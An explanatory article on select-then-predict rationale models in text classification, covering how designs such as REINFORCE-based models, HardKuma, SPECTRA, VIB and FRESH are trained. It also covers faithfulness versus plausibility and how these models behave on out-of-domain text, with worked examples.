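# Select-then-predict rationale models and how well they generalise to out-of-domain text

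## What select-then-predict models are and what can fail on new text

A select-then-predict model is a text classifier that works in two steps. A selector reads the whole text and keeps a small part of it, the rationale. A classifier then predicts the label from the rationale alone. This design is meant to let people see which words the classifier had available. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained the first influential neural model of this kind on beer reviews. When it predicts five stars for a beer's colour, it should also return a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Later papers call the selector an extractor, a generator or a rationalizer, and the classifier a predictor.

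Researchers at first tested these models mostly in-domain, on text from the same distribution as the training data. Classifiers in use also receive out-of-domain text, which comes from a different distribution. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) studied that case in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, using models built on BERT (a pre-trained language model) and on bi-LSTMs (an older type of recurrent network). Models of that size remained normal in this line of work. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks and BERT, and used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model only for comparison.

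### One review, two kinds of explanation

For example, a film review might say, "The plot drags and the music is loud, but the acting is superb and I would happily watch it again." The selector reads the whole review and keeps "acting is superb" and "happily watch it again". The classifier receives only those seven words, without the complaint about the plot, and returns "positive".

A post-hoc explanation selects the rationale after the prediction. A full-text model reads the whole sentence, including the slow plot, and predicts "positive". A feature attribution method then scores each word for its importance to that prediction, and the top-scoring words become the rationale. They may be the same seven words, but they are an estimate of what mattered to the full-text model, and the estimate can be wrong. In the two-step model, the rationale is exactly the text the classifier received, so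 there is no need to estimate which words it used as input.

The aims differ too. According to *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), rationale extraction is after words that people can interpret, while work on post-hoc methods often goes after good scores on mathematical measures of faithfulness. (Researchers also use "rationale" for a free-text explanation that a model generates. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) covers that kind, on 19 out-of-domain datasets, and its results do not carry over to word selection.)

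### Faithful is not the same as plausible

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. *Plausibility* is how well a rationale agrees with what people consider the reason for the label. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who receives a model's prediction about reoffending, along with an explanation. An explanation that is convincing but misdescribes the model may be the worst case. They also ruled out asking people to grade faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

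The gap shows up in *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with passages that people had marked as evidence for the label. On its film reviews, the researchers ranked words for the same model in several ways, including attention (weights that the network itself assigns to words) and LIME (a method that fits a simple model to predictions on altered copies of the text). Attention agreed better with the human markings, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 on a scale that ends at 1. Random scores got 0.259, so LIME was barely better than chance by this measure. Yet when the researchers deleted the top-ranked words, the model's confidence fell by an average of 0.187 for LIME's words and only 0.129 for attention's, so attention was the less faithful ranking, at least on this test.

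The deletion test measures *comprehensiveness*, which is how much a prediction weakens when the rationale is removed from the text. *Sufficiency* is how well the rationale alone reproduces the prediction. For the film review, comprehensiveness is high if the remaining text ("The plot drags and the music is loud, but the…") no longer yields a confident "positive", and sufficiency is high if the seven kept words still yield one on their own.

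Researchers disagree about whether select-then-predict models are faithful by design. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) argued in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that the selected snippet is a faithful explanation because the classifier saw no other text. DeYoung and colleagues accepted this and, for such models, reported only agreement with human markings. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that a claim of inherent interpretability must be verified with the same tests as any post-hoc method, and that faithfulness is a matter of degree.

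The selector sees the full text, so it can predict the label itself and encode it in the words it selects. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that contains a complete full-text classifier. It selects the first word of a review if it classifies the review as positive, and the first two words if negative. The second classifier, which receives only the selected words, can then get the label by counting them. The model is as accurate as a full-text model, but the rationale doesn't explain the prediction.

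*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives a less artificial example, the hypothetical review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." If "Iran" goes with negative reviews in the training data even more reliably than "disappointed" does, the selector can predict a negative label from "Iran" but pass the classifier "disappointed", which looks like a reasonable rationale. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" then flips the prediction, although the classifier never received either word.

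These are thought experiments, but the same paper has a hint that something similar happens in practice. Its two authors trained a separate network to guess a model's decision from only the positions of the kept words, without the words themselves. On film reviews, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time, the network was right 69% of the time for the 2016 design of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola and 54% for the model of Jain and colleagues. This shows that the classifier could use the positions, though the two authors acknowledge that it does not prove the classifier does so.

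### Three meanings of "sufficient"

Papers on rationales use the word "sufficient" for claims that need separating before anyone asks whether sufficiency survives a change of text.

Sometimes "faithful" means only that the classifier received nothing but the rationale. Liu and colleagues call this guarantee "certification of exclusion" and say that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. That is true of the classifier, but unselected words can still affect the prediction through the selector, as "Iran" did. The guarantee follows from how the parts connect, so it holds for any text, even random letters, and is therefore no evidence that a model works on new text.

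A stronger claim is that the rationale contains enough information to recover the true label. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* requires this of a rationale. The phrase "Acting is superb" meets the requirement, but "The music is" does not.

The remaining claim is that the rationale reproduces what a full-text model would predict from the whole text. DeYoung and colleagues measure a version of this by comparing one model's confidence on the full text with its confidence on the rationale. This comparison doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct. If a full-text model wrongly classifies the film review as negative because of "drags", then "drags" alone reproduces the prediction very well but is useless for recovering the correct label.

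Lei and colleagues already used the word both ways. Their definition requires a rationale to give nearly the same prediction as the original input, while their training objective measures the prediction's distance from the true rating. The difference hardly matters on text where full-text models are nearly always right. Under a domain shift, these models make more mistakes, so a rationale can match the full-text model's prediction and still give the wrong label. Both of these claims can fail on new text.

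They can diverge even within one dataset, as an experiment by Liu and colleagues shows. They trained a selector to keep 10% of each beer review regardless of the label, and then trained a classifier on these arbitrary snippets. The classifier reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A model trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same snippets, not far above chance. So a snippet can be enough for one model to predict the label but not for another.

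Some of that gap may arise because a full-text model was not trained on fragments, so its output on them can be arbitrary. Zheng and colleagues raise this objection against tests with masked text in general. But the snippet classifier also did badly on held-out reviews from the same source, as its 95% came from accidental patterns in the training snippets.

### Kinds of shift, and how researchers test for them

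The simplest shift is to another product or genre. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained models on one set of reviews and tested them on another, using two sets of film reviews and a set of Yelp reviews in one group, and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments in the other. The task is still to judge whether the reviewer is pleased, but the vocabulary changes.

Topics and vocabulary can also change over time, even when the source and task are nominally the same. *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2022) compares test data from the same period as the training data (synchronous) with test data from a different period (asynchronous).

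In other cases, the words are familiar but their link to the label changes. If "Iran" is associated with negative reviews in the training data, that correlation is spurious. It need not hold elsewhere, and it may well reverse in reviews from a festival of Iranian cinema. Researchers often divide the training data into environments, which are groups of examples with different data distributions, because a link that holds in one group but not in another may be spurious.

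Finally, someone can insert irrelevant text into the input. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, added sentences to test inputs without changing the correct label. In their opening example, a favourable beer review gains the sentence "The tea looks horrible." A full-text model then gets the review wrong. The selector of a rationale model leaves "horrible" out, and the classifier still answers correctly. The two-step design can therefore protect the classifier from irrelevant text if the selector drops it.

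In most cross-dataset tests, researchers train a model on one dataset and run it on another without retraining (a zero-shot test), so it cannot learn the new vocabulary. Both datasets must use the same labels, which is why Chrysostomou and Aletras kept the two-label film and Yelp datasets separate from the three-label Amazon ones.

The results are macro-F1 scores. For each class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts given that label that truly belong to the class) and recall (the share of texts in the class that the model labels correctly). Macro-F1 is the plain average over classes. Suppose 90 of 100 reviews are positive and a model predicts "positive" every time. Its accuracy is 90%, but its F1 is about 0.95 on the positive class and 0 on the negative one, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47. A new dataset may have a different mix of labels, and that alone can make a model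 that over-predicts the common class look better or worse.

Full-text models also lose accuracy on new datasets, so a drop in macro-F1 is not by itself evidence against selecting rationales. The useful comparison is with a full-text model of the same type, trained and tested on the same datasets.

### Where a film model breaks on a restaurant review

The film-review model might then receive this invented restaurant review: "The room was plain, but the pizza was thin, smoky and properly cheesy, and we have booked again for Friday." The writer is clearly pleased, but the model can still fail at several points, and we can't distinguish these failures from macro-F1 alone.

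**The selector misses the informative words.** "Plain" is a common complaint in film reviews, but "smoky" and "booked again" are not common praise there. If the selector keeps only "the room was plain", even a perfect classifier will answer "negative".

Chrysostomou and Aletras give real examples of models choosing different words, based on the kind of attribution scores that also drive the selector in one of their two-step models. In a pantry review that began with "Delicious", the model trained on pantry reviews gave weight to that word, while models trained on the two music categories gave weight to "good" and "would recommend". In a Yelp review of a pastry, the Yelp model picked out "must taste", while the film models picked out "amazing". These differences are not errors in themselves, since "amazing" is also good evidence in a restaurant review. The risk is in texts like the pizza review,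 where all the praise is in words that the selector has not learned to keep.

Much smaller changes can alter which words a selector picks. Zheng and colleagues trained two rationale models on film-review sentences, then replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Even where the predicted label stayed the same, the rationale changed in about a third of cases for the more accurate model and just under a quarter for the other. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) reports that deliberate attacks also change rationales without changing predictions. A correct label on new text therefore doesn't prove that the selector chose a good rationale.

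**The classifier misreads a good rationale.** Suppose the selector keeps "properly cheesy", which is about the best evidence in the text. In film reviews "cheesy" is an insult, so a classifier that learned the word there will predict "negative". Jacovi and Goldberg list among the practical uses of highlighted words that a developer can see whether a model used the wrong part of the input or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part. The two errors need different fixes, though the highlight may hide which one occurred, as in the "Iran" case. Chen and colleagues restricted their tests to added sentences because a classifier can fail even with a good rationale. If someone rewrites the relevant passage itself, the selector may find it and the classifier may still misread it.

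**The rationale has an unfamiliar length or form.** If the training reviews ran to 200 words and the selector kept a tenth, the classifier learned from rationales of about 20 words. The pizza review has only 20 words, so its rationale would be two words, perhaps "properly" and "again", which is far shorter than those the classifier was trained on. The form can also change. Jain and colleagues distinguish rationales that are one continuous span from rationales made of the highest-scoring words wherever they occur. A classifier trained on whole phrases may do badly with scattered words.

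The number of words a selector keeps can change on new text. In the study by Chrysostomou and Aletras, this happened with HardKuma, whose selector can keep a different number of words in each text. After training on single sentences from film reviews, it kept 57% of the words in-domain and 33% on Yelp. After training on Yelp, it kept 7% of the words in Yelp reviews, about 11 per review, and 14% in the film sentences. The share doubled, but the film sentences average only 17 words, so the classifier received two or three words instead of about 11.

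## How the selector and the classifier are built and trained

Whether a rationale grows or shrinks on new text depends partly on the selector's design. In some designs the researchers fix the share of words to keep in advance, while HardKuma learns it. The designs also differ in how the selector learns, which is the hard part because the training data contain only texts and labels, with no marks showing which words to keep.

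Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how much the error would change if a parameter changed slightly. A yes-or-no choice of words has no useful gradient. Suppose the selector reads the ten-word review "The plot drags but the acting is superb and moving", keeps every word that scores above 0.5, and gives "superb" 0.70. If that score rises to 0.71, the classifier still receives the same words and makes the same error, so the gradient provides no information about whether "superb" was a good choice. Trying every possible rationale isn't feasible either. A ten-word review has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rationales, and a beer review of 145 words, the average length in the data of Lei and colleagues, has more than 10⁴³.

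### Sampling rationales

Lei and colleagues got around this by making the selector random. A recurrent network reads the text in both directions and gives each word a probability of being kept. During training the model draws a rationale z, a string of ones and zeros, from these probabilities. The classifier predicts the rating from the kept words, and the draw receives a cost:

cost(z, x, y) = ‖f(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

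Here x is the text, y the true rating and f(z, x) the classifier's prediction, so the first term is the prediction error. The λ₁ term counts the kept words. The λ₂ term counts the switches between kept and dropped words, which favours phrases over scattered words. In the ten-word review, "superb and moving" and "drags … superb … moving" both have three words. The phrase has one switch and the scattered words have five, so the penalty for the scattered words is 4λ₂ higher. The researchers set λ₁ and λ₂ by hand.

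Training minimises the expected cost over all the rationales that the selector might draw. For the classifier this is routine, since its error on a given draw has an ordinary gradient. For the selector's parameters θ, the derivation uses the fact that the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p:

∂E[cost]/∂θ = Σ cost · ∂p(z|x)/∂θ = Σ cost · p(z|x) · ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ = E[cost · ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ]

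The sums run over all possible rationales, but the last expression is an average, so a few random draws are enough to estimate it. This estimator is called REINFORCE. Over many updates, rationales with higher loss become less likely relative to those with lower loss. The estimate is noisy because each draw gets a single loss for the whole selection. If the model draws "but", "the" and "superb" and predicts well, "but" and "the" get credit along with "superb".

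The method worked well on beer reviews. For appearance ratings, 96% of the words the model selected were in sentences that people had labelled as about appearance. An attention baseline reached 81% and a simple linear classifier 38% when selecting about the same share of words. Jain and colleagues had more trouble when they retrained the model with BERT on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from film reviews. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across random seeds, the numbers that initialise the random choices in training, and they had to search extensively for good values of λ₁ and λ₂.

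Many later versions replace REINFORCE with the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which adds random noise to each word's score and passes the result through a steep S-shaped curve instead of a hard cut-off. The curve has a gradient, and its output is between 0 and 1, usually close to one or the other. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) used the trick to make training faster and more stable. By the time of *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023), it was a standard part of the model, together with a length penalty that pulls the share of words kept towards a preset level.

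### HardKuma

HardKuma, the model of Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaces the yes-or-no choice with a variable that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b. They set the shape of a Kumaraswamy distribution, a family of distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1 that closely resembles the better-known beta distribution. The model then draws a weight for the word in four steps:

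1. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Turn it into a Kumaraswamy draw, k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a).
3. Stretch the draw to t = l + (r − l)k, where l is slightly below 0 and r slightly above 1, for instance −0.1 and 1.1.
4. Clip it: the weight h is 0 if t is negative, 1 if t is above 1, and t otherwise.

The model multiplies the word's vector by the weight h before passing it to the classifier, so a weight of 0 removes the word. Without the stretch, the weight would never be 0, because a Kumaraswamy draw is never exactly 0. All the randomness comes from u, which doesn't depend on the selector, so for any given u the weight is a function of a and b that the training procedure can differentiate. But a clipped draw gives no gradient for its word, so the classifier's error trains the selector only through weights strictly between 0 and 1.

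The probability that a word gets weight 0 has an exact formula:

P(h = 0) = 1 − (1 − cᵃ)ᵇ, with c = −l/(r − l)

The expected number of kept words is the sum of 1 − P(h = 0) over the words, which is also exact and differentiable. Bastings and colleagues used this to train the selector to keep a chosen share of the text. They added λ × (expected share − target share) to the loss and let λ change during training (a Lagrangian relaxation). The weight λ rises while the selector keeps too much text, which increases the pressure to drop words, and falls when it keeps too little.

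The table illustrates this with the ten-word review, using l = −0.1 and r = 1.1. The values of a and b are invented, as are the scores in the last column, which are used in the FRESH example below.

| Word | a, b | Chance of weight 0 | Chance of weight 1 | Weight at test time | FRESH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.3, 3 | 0.85 | under 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
| plot | 0.3, 3 | 0.85 | under 0.01 | 0 | 0.08 |
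| drags | 1, 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| but | 0.3, 3 | 0.85 | under 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 |
| the | 0.3, 3 | 0.85 | under 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
| acting | 0.3, 3 | 0.85 | under 0.01 | 0 | 0.12 |
| is | 0.3, 3 | 0.85 | under 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 |
| superb | 3, 0.3 | under 0.01 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.28 |
| and | 0.3, 3 | 0.85 | under 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 |
| moving | 3, 0.3 | under 0.01 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.17 |

Suppose a training step draws u = 0.5 for three of the words. For "plot", k is about 0.005, the stretched value is −0.09, and the clipped weight is 0. For "superb", k is 0.97, the stretched value is 1.06, and the weight is 1. For "drags", all three values are 0.5, so the classifier receives the word at half strength, and a small change in a or b for this word would change the prediction. The expected number of kept words is about 3.9 out of ten. With a target of 30%, λ would keep rising until the selector dropped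 more words.

At test time, the model does not sample weights at random. For each word, it chooses whichever is most likely: a weight of 0, a weight of 1 or a weight in between. If the weight is in between, the model uses the distribution's mean. The rationale here would be "drags", "superb" and "moving", with "drags" at half weight, which plain highlighting would not show.

Bastings and colleagues compared HardKuma with their own REINFORCE version of the older model. On five-class SST, with about 40% of the words kept, HardKuma classified 45.8% of the test sentences correctly and the REINFORCE model 42.2%. A bi-LSTM that read every word got 47.4%. On beer reviews, HardKuma raised the share of selected words that fell in the right sentences from about 80% to 90% for palate, but only from 95% to 98% for appearance. When they tried to use λ in the same way to control how much text the REINFORCE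 model selected, training became unstable and the selector sometimes kept every word.

### Budgets and bottlenecks

The model of Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, has no random draws even in training. The selector gives each word a score sᵢ, and the model then solves a small optimisation problem:

maximise Σ sᵢzᵢ + Σ rᵢzᵢzᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σ zᵢ², with every zᵢ between 0 and 1 and Σ zᵢ no larger than the budget B

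The rᵢ terms reward keeping neighbouring words together. The squared term makes the solution change gradually with the scores, so a gradient exists. LP-SparseMAP, the method for solving such problems, still tends to set many weights to exactly 0.

Without the reward for neighbours, the weights are easy to work out by hand. The model lowers all the scores by the same amount and clips them to the range from 0 to 1, choosing the amount so that the weights fit the budget. Suppose "superb" scores 1.6, "moving" 1.1, "drags" 0.8 and "acting" 0.3, the rest score below 0, and the budget is two words. Lowering every score by 0.45 gives weights of 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to two. If the score for "drags" rises a little, its weight rises and the weight for "moving" falls, so training can adjust the scores according to whether that change helps. At test time Guerreiro and Martins in effect multiply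 the scores by 1,000 first, which pushes nearly all the weights to 0 or 1. In this example, "superb" and "moving" then get weights of 1 and "drags" gets 0.

With bi-LSTMs and a budget of 20% of the words, SPECTRA reached a macro-F1 of 0.90 on IMDB film reviews, the same as the full-text model, and 0.80 on SST, where the full-text model scored 0.83. Results across five seeds stayed within about 0.02. Carefully tuned HardKuma models scored 0.87 on IMDB and 0.80 on SST, but a few seeds produced models that selected nothing. Simpler deterministic selectors predicted about as well as SPECTRA but controlled the length of their selections poorly. One kept anywhere from 3% to 98% of the words in beer reviews, depending on the seed, so SPECTRA's main advantage is the budget. SPECTRA is slow to train, taking ten minutes per pass through the IMDB data, while HardKuma takes two.

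Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, control length through a probability. Their model is known as VIB, for variational information bottleneck. The idea of an information bottleneck is to keep as little information about the input as possible while keeping what predicts the label. VIB selects whole sentences, and its training loss is

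E[−log q(y | kept sentences)] + β Σ KL(pⱼ ‖ π)

where q is the classifier's probability for the true label, pⱼ is the selector's probability of keeping sentence j, and π is the share that the researchers want to keep. The KL divergence measures how far pⱼ is from π. With π at 0.2, the penalty is zero for pⱼ = 0.2, about 1.15 for pⱼ = 0.9 and about 0.18 for pⱼ = 0.01. A penalty on the number of kept sentences always rewards dropping one more, but this penalty also rises when the probability falls below the target. A sentence has to improve the prediction enough to justify moving its probability away from π in either direction.

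VIB uses the Gumbel-Softmax trick in training and keeps the highest-scoring sentences, up to the share π, at test time. With BERT, it scored an F1 of 84.0 on the film reviews in the ERASER benchmark, against 78.6 for a version with a plain count penalty and 91.0 for a full-text model. On FEVER, where the task is to check claims against Wikipedia, the three scores were 84.7, 83.1 and 89.5. When Paranjape and colleagues added human-marked rationales for a quarter of the training examples, VIB's score rose to 88.8 on FEVER but only to 85.4 on the film reviews.

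Training can also avoid hard selection. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, split each document into sentences and ran BERT on each sentence separately, along with the claim or question. Each sentence gets its own prediction, error and confidence (the highest class score). A softmax turns the confidences into weights that add up to 1, and training minimises the weighted sum of the errors. To lower that sum, the model must be confident about sentences that lead to the correct label. At test time, the most confident sentence is the rationale and its prediction is the answer, so the same network is both selector and classifier.

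Without human-marked rationales, this model nearly matched a full-text BERT on FEVER, with a macro-F1 of 90.1 against 90.2. On MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions whose answers require several sentences, it came within about two points. On film reviews it scored only 53.3, against 90.1 for the full-text model. Glockner and colleagues attribute this partly to the small training set but mainly to film reviews usually containing evidence for both labels. In "The plot drags. The acting is superb." each sentence supports a confident prediction, and the model cannot weigh one against the other.

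### FRESH

The FRESH model of Jain and colleagues has three stages, and nothing in them requires a gradient through the selection:

1. Train an ordinary full-text classifier, and score every word with a feature attribution method.
2. Keep either the k highest-scoring words wherever they stand, or the span of k words with the highest total score.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the kept words and the original labels.

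At test time, the first model scores the words of a new text, the same rule picks the rationale, and only the last classifier predicts. With k at 30%, the rationale for the ten-word review is three words long. Using the invented scores in the table, the top three words are "drags", "superb" and "moving". The best three-word span is "superb and moving", with a total of 0.48, ahead of "acting is superb" at 0.43. Selecting individual words therefore gives FRESH's classifier a complaint and two compliments without the word "but" that connects them, while selecting a span gives it a readable phrase that leaves out the complaint.

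Jain and colleagues also trained a separate network to imitate the selection rule. This alone did not improve results, but it let them add human-marked rationales to the network's training data, which helped slightly on one of two datasets. For a fair comparison, they rebuilt the older designs with BERT too. The table gives macro-F1 for the best variant of each design.

| Dataset (share of words kept) | Full text | FRESH | REINFORCE model | HardKuma |
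|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, film-review sentences (20%) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| AGNews, news topics (20%) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Evidence Inference, medical abstracts (10%) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Movies, whole film reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 | not reported |
| MultiRC, reading comprehension (20%) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

FRESH comes close to the full-text model on most datasets and beats the other designs on four of the five. How impressive this is depends on the dataset. The full film reviews average 728 words, so a 30% rationale is about 220 words long. In a separate test, people who read only a random continuous 30% of such a review guessed its label correctly 84% of the time, compared with 92% when they read FRESH's spans. The SST sentences are so short that the classifier gets only three or four words, and FRESH scores nine points below the full-text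 model on them.

The comparison with HardKuma is not entirely fair. Jain and colleagues did not tune HardKuma. They also imposed the same fixed length on all models at test time, because both end-to-end designs tended to select everything or nothing. Guerreiro and Martins later found that HardKuma performs poorly with an imposed length and needs its own test-time rule. With that rule and careful tuning, their HardKuma reached 0.80 on SST and 0.90 on AGNews, using smaller networks than BERT.

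### Five ways to score the words

FRESH accepts any attribution method. The scores do not have to explain the first model faithfully, because they are used only to select words for the last model. Chrysostomou and Aletras used five attribution methods, both for FRESH and for post-hoc explanations.

*Attention* uses the network's attention weights as scores. For BERT, Jain and colleagues used the second-to-last layer's attention weights from the marker at the start of the input to each word, because BERT uses that marker's vector to make its prediction. BERT splits rare words into pieces and has several sets of attention weights per layer, so they added up the weights of each word's pieces and averaged over the sets.

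*Scaled attention* multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight. If a word receives a lot of attention but doesn't affect the output, its gradient is close to zero, and so is its score.

*Input times gradient* multiplies the word's vector by the gradient of the predicted class's output with respect to that vector. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the vector, so the score can be misleading about the effect of removing the word. Suppose a model's output is 2v, capped at 1, where v is the strength of the evidence the word provides. At v = 1 the output is flat, so the gradient is 0 and the word scores 0, although removing it would lower the output from 1 to 0.

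*Integrated gradients* fixes this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from an empty reference input to the real one, then multiplying by the difference between the two inputs. In the imaginary model, the gradient is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 1 and the word scores 1. *DeepLift* fixes it without a path, by comparing every neuron's activation on the real input with its activation on the reference and tracing the differences back to the words. Chrysostomou and Aletras used vectors of zeros as the reference for both.

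In FRESH, DeepLift was more reliable than a plain gradient but integrated gradients was not, although in theory both should be. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained and tested in-domain on IMDB, keeping just 2% of the words, and measured a macro-F1 of 87.9 with scaled attention, 87.2 with DeepLift and 80.4 with attention. Input times gradient and integrated gradients both scored about 60, and the full text scored 91.1. All five methods used the same networks and kept the same number of words, so the differences between them come from which words each method picked. A FRESH result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attribution method.

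### Why BERT helped so little

BERT clearly outperforms a bi-LSTM when both read the full text. On SST, Jain and colleagues report 0.90 for BERT, and Guerreiro and Martins report 0.83 for a bi-LSTM. Two-step models trained end to end mostly didn't gain as much from BERT. Chrysostomou and Aletras built HardKuma with BERT and tuned it, but it was at best comparable to the bi-LSTM version, so they used the bi-LSTM in their study. Guerreiro and Martins kept to bi-LSTMs after finding them competitive with others' published BERT results.

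Jain and colleagues suggest this may happen because HardKuma and similar models remove a word by replacing its vector with zeros. BERT was pre-trained on complete text, so inputs full of zeros may disrupt it, especially if researchers freeze its lower layers, as Jain and colleagues did to save computing power. A bi-LSTM trained from scratch can adapt to the zeros. The noisy training signal is probably also a cause, since the REINFORCE model with BERT varied so much from seed to seed.

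Other designs fit this explanation. FRESH gives BERT a short text without gaps. Glockner and colleagues give it complete sentences, and their model, although trained end to end, performed about as well as full-text BERT on two of three datasets. VIB blocks attention to the dropped sentences in every layer of the classifier instead of zeroing their words at the input. It trained well enough, though it was still seven points behind on film reviews. Chen and colleagues later rebuilt both VIB and SPECTRA with one BERT as the selector and another as the classifier, so joint training with pre-trained encoders is possible. But these models differ in too many ways to show that zeroed words are the cause.

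All of this evidence dates from 2020 to 2022 and concerns networks of about BERT's size. It is an open question whether the same difficulties would arise if the selector were a much larger language model.

### What the designs change on new text

| Design | Rationale length at test time | Training | Selection during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE model | learned, unless researchers impose a length | joint | random |
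| HardKuma | learned, varies from text to text | joint | random |
| SPECTRA | at most a preset share | joint | deterministic |
| VIB | preset share of sentences | joint | random |
| Sentence-level model | one sentence, or up to two | one shared network | weights all sentences |
| FRESH | preset share | in stages | deterministic |

A change of dataset shows first in the length of the rationales. HardKuma's target length is an average over the training texts and isn't enforced on other texts, so its rationales shrank or grew in the cross-dataset tests. Selecting a preset share of the words prevents this, but that share may be wrong for the new text. When Guerreiro and Martins varied SPECTRA's budget (with a single seed), it scored 0.89 on IMDB with either 20% or 2% of the words. On SST, its score fell from 0.80 at 20% to 0.58 at 2%, because 2% of a short sentence is less than one word. A model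 moved from long reviews to short ones would therefore need a larger share. Chrysostomou and Aletras made a similar adjustment for FRESH by using the rationale length of whichever dataset they tested on, which requires knowing in advance what kind of text the model will receive and how much of it to keep.

Joint training lets the selector and the classifier adapt to each other. The classifier learns from whatever words the selector picks, and the selector is rewarded for picking words that this classifier can use, even if they would mean nothing to another reader. In FRESH, the selector gets no such reward, because the words are fixed before the last classifier is trained. The two therefore can't develop a private code through this feedback, though the selected words can still reflect the first model's prediction. Staged training also makes repairs easier. If the selected words are poor on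 a new kind of text, a developer can switch to another attribution method and retrain only the last classifier.

Randomness in training mainly affects how far one can trust a comparison. After training, HardKuma, VIB and the others select deterministically, so the same text always gets the same rationale. But two training runs can produce very different selectors. Guerreiro and Martins found that, on beer reviews, agreement between HardKuma's rationales and the human markings ranged from 0.00 to 0.90 across five seeds, while SPECTRA's ranged from 0.56 to 0.68. With that much variation on in-domain text, a difference of a few points between two datasets is weak evidence unless it persists across several seeds.

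## What theory says about which words get selected and when they mislead

Apart from FRESH, most of these designs train the selector towards the same goal, which is to keep the words that best predict the label within a length limit. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, call this the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion and write it as

maximise I(Y; Z) over all m in S, where Z = m ⊙ X

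Here X is the text, Y is the label and m is a mask of ones and zeros. Z is the rationale left after masking, and S is the set of masks that select few enough words without scattering them too much. The mutual information I(Y; Z) equals H(Y) − H(Y|Z), where the entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before reading the rationale and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty afterwards.

The selector can't change H(Y), so maximising the information means making H(Y|Z) as small as possible. Training does this indirectly by minimising cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Cross-entropy is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the classifier gave to the true label. For a given selector, the lowest possible cross-entropy is exactly H(Y|Z), and a classifier reaches it when its probabilities match the real label frequencies given Z. A selector that lets a good classifier reach a lower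 loss has therefore found a rationale with more mutual information, regardless of why its words predict the label.

### Three equally good clues

Chang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a beer review labelled by whether the reviewer gave the smell a good score. The review contains remarks about the smell and the palate, and an overall verdict. The smell remark is the real reason for the score. The overall verdict is partly an effect of the score, since a beer that smells good gets a better verdict. The palate remark has no direct link to the smell score but correlates with the other two.

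In their simplified version, each remark is either favourable or unfavourable, and three rules connect them:

- Half of the smell remarks are favourable, and the label agrees with the smell remark 90% of the time.
- The overall verdict agrees with the label 90% of the time.
- The palate remark matches the other two when they agree with each other, and is a coin flip when they don't.

Under the last rule, the palate remark copies one of the other two remarks at random. Both of those agree with the label 90% of the time, so the palate remark does too. Each remark alone provides 0.53 of a possible 1 bit of information about the label, so if the rationale has room for only one, MMI gives no reason to prefer the smell remark. With room for two, MMI favours adding the overall verdict, an effect of the label, because the smell remark and the verdict together provide 0.74 bits, more than any other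 pair.

Suppose a better-smelling brand gets favourable smell remarks in 60% of its reviews, and all the other rules stay the same. Of 1,000 such reviews, 580 (540 + 40) have a positive label. The overall verdict is favourable in 90% of those (522) and in 10% of the 420 negative ones (42), which makes 564 reviews. The label is positive in 522 of these 564, or 92.6%. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

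| Remark | Favourable remark, positive label: original brand | Better-smelling brand | Unfavourable remark, negative label: original brand | Better-smelling brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell (cause) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Overall verdict (effect) | 90% | 92.6% | 90% | 86.7% |
| Palate (correlate) | 90% | 91.2% | 90% | 88.3% |

Only the smell remark means the same thing for both brands. Accuracy would not reveal this, because each remark still matches the label in exactly 90% of all reviews of either brand.

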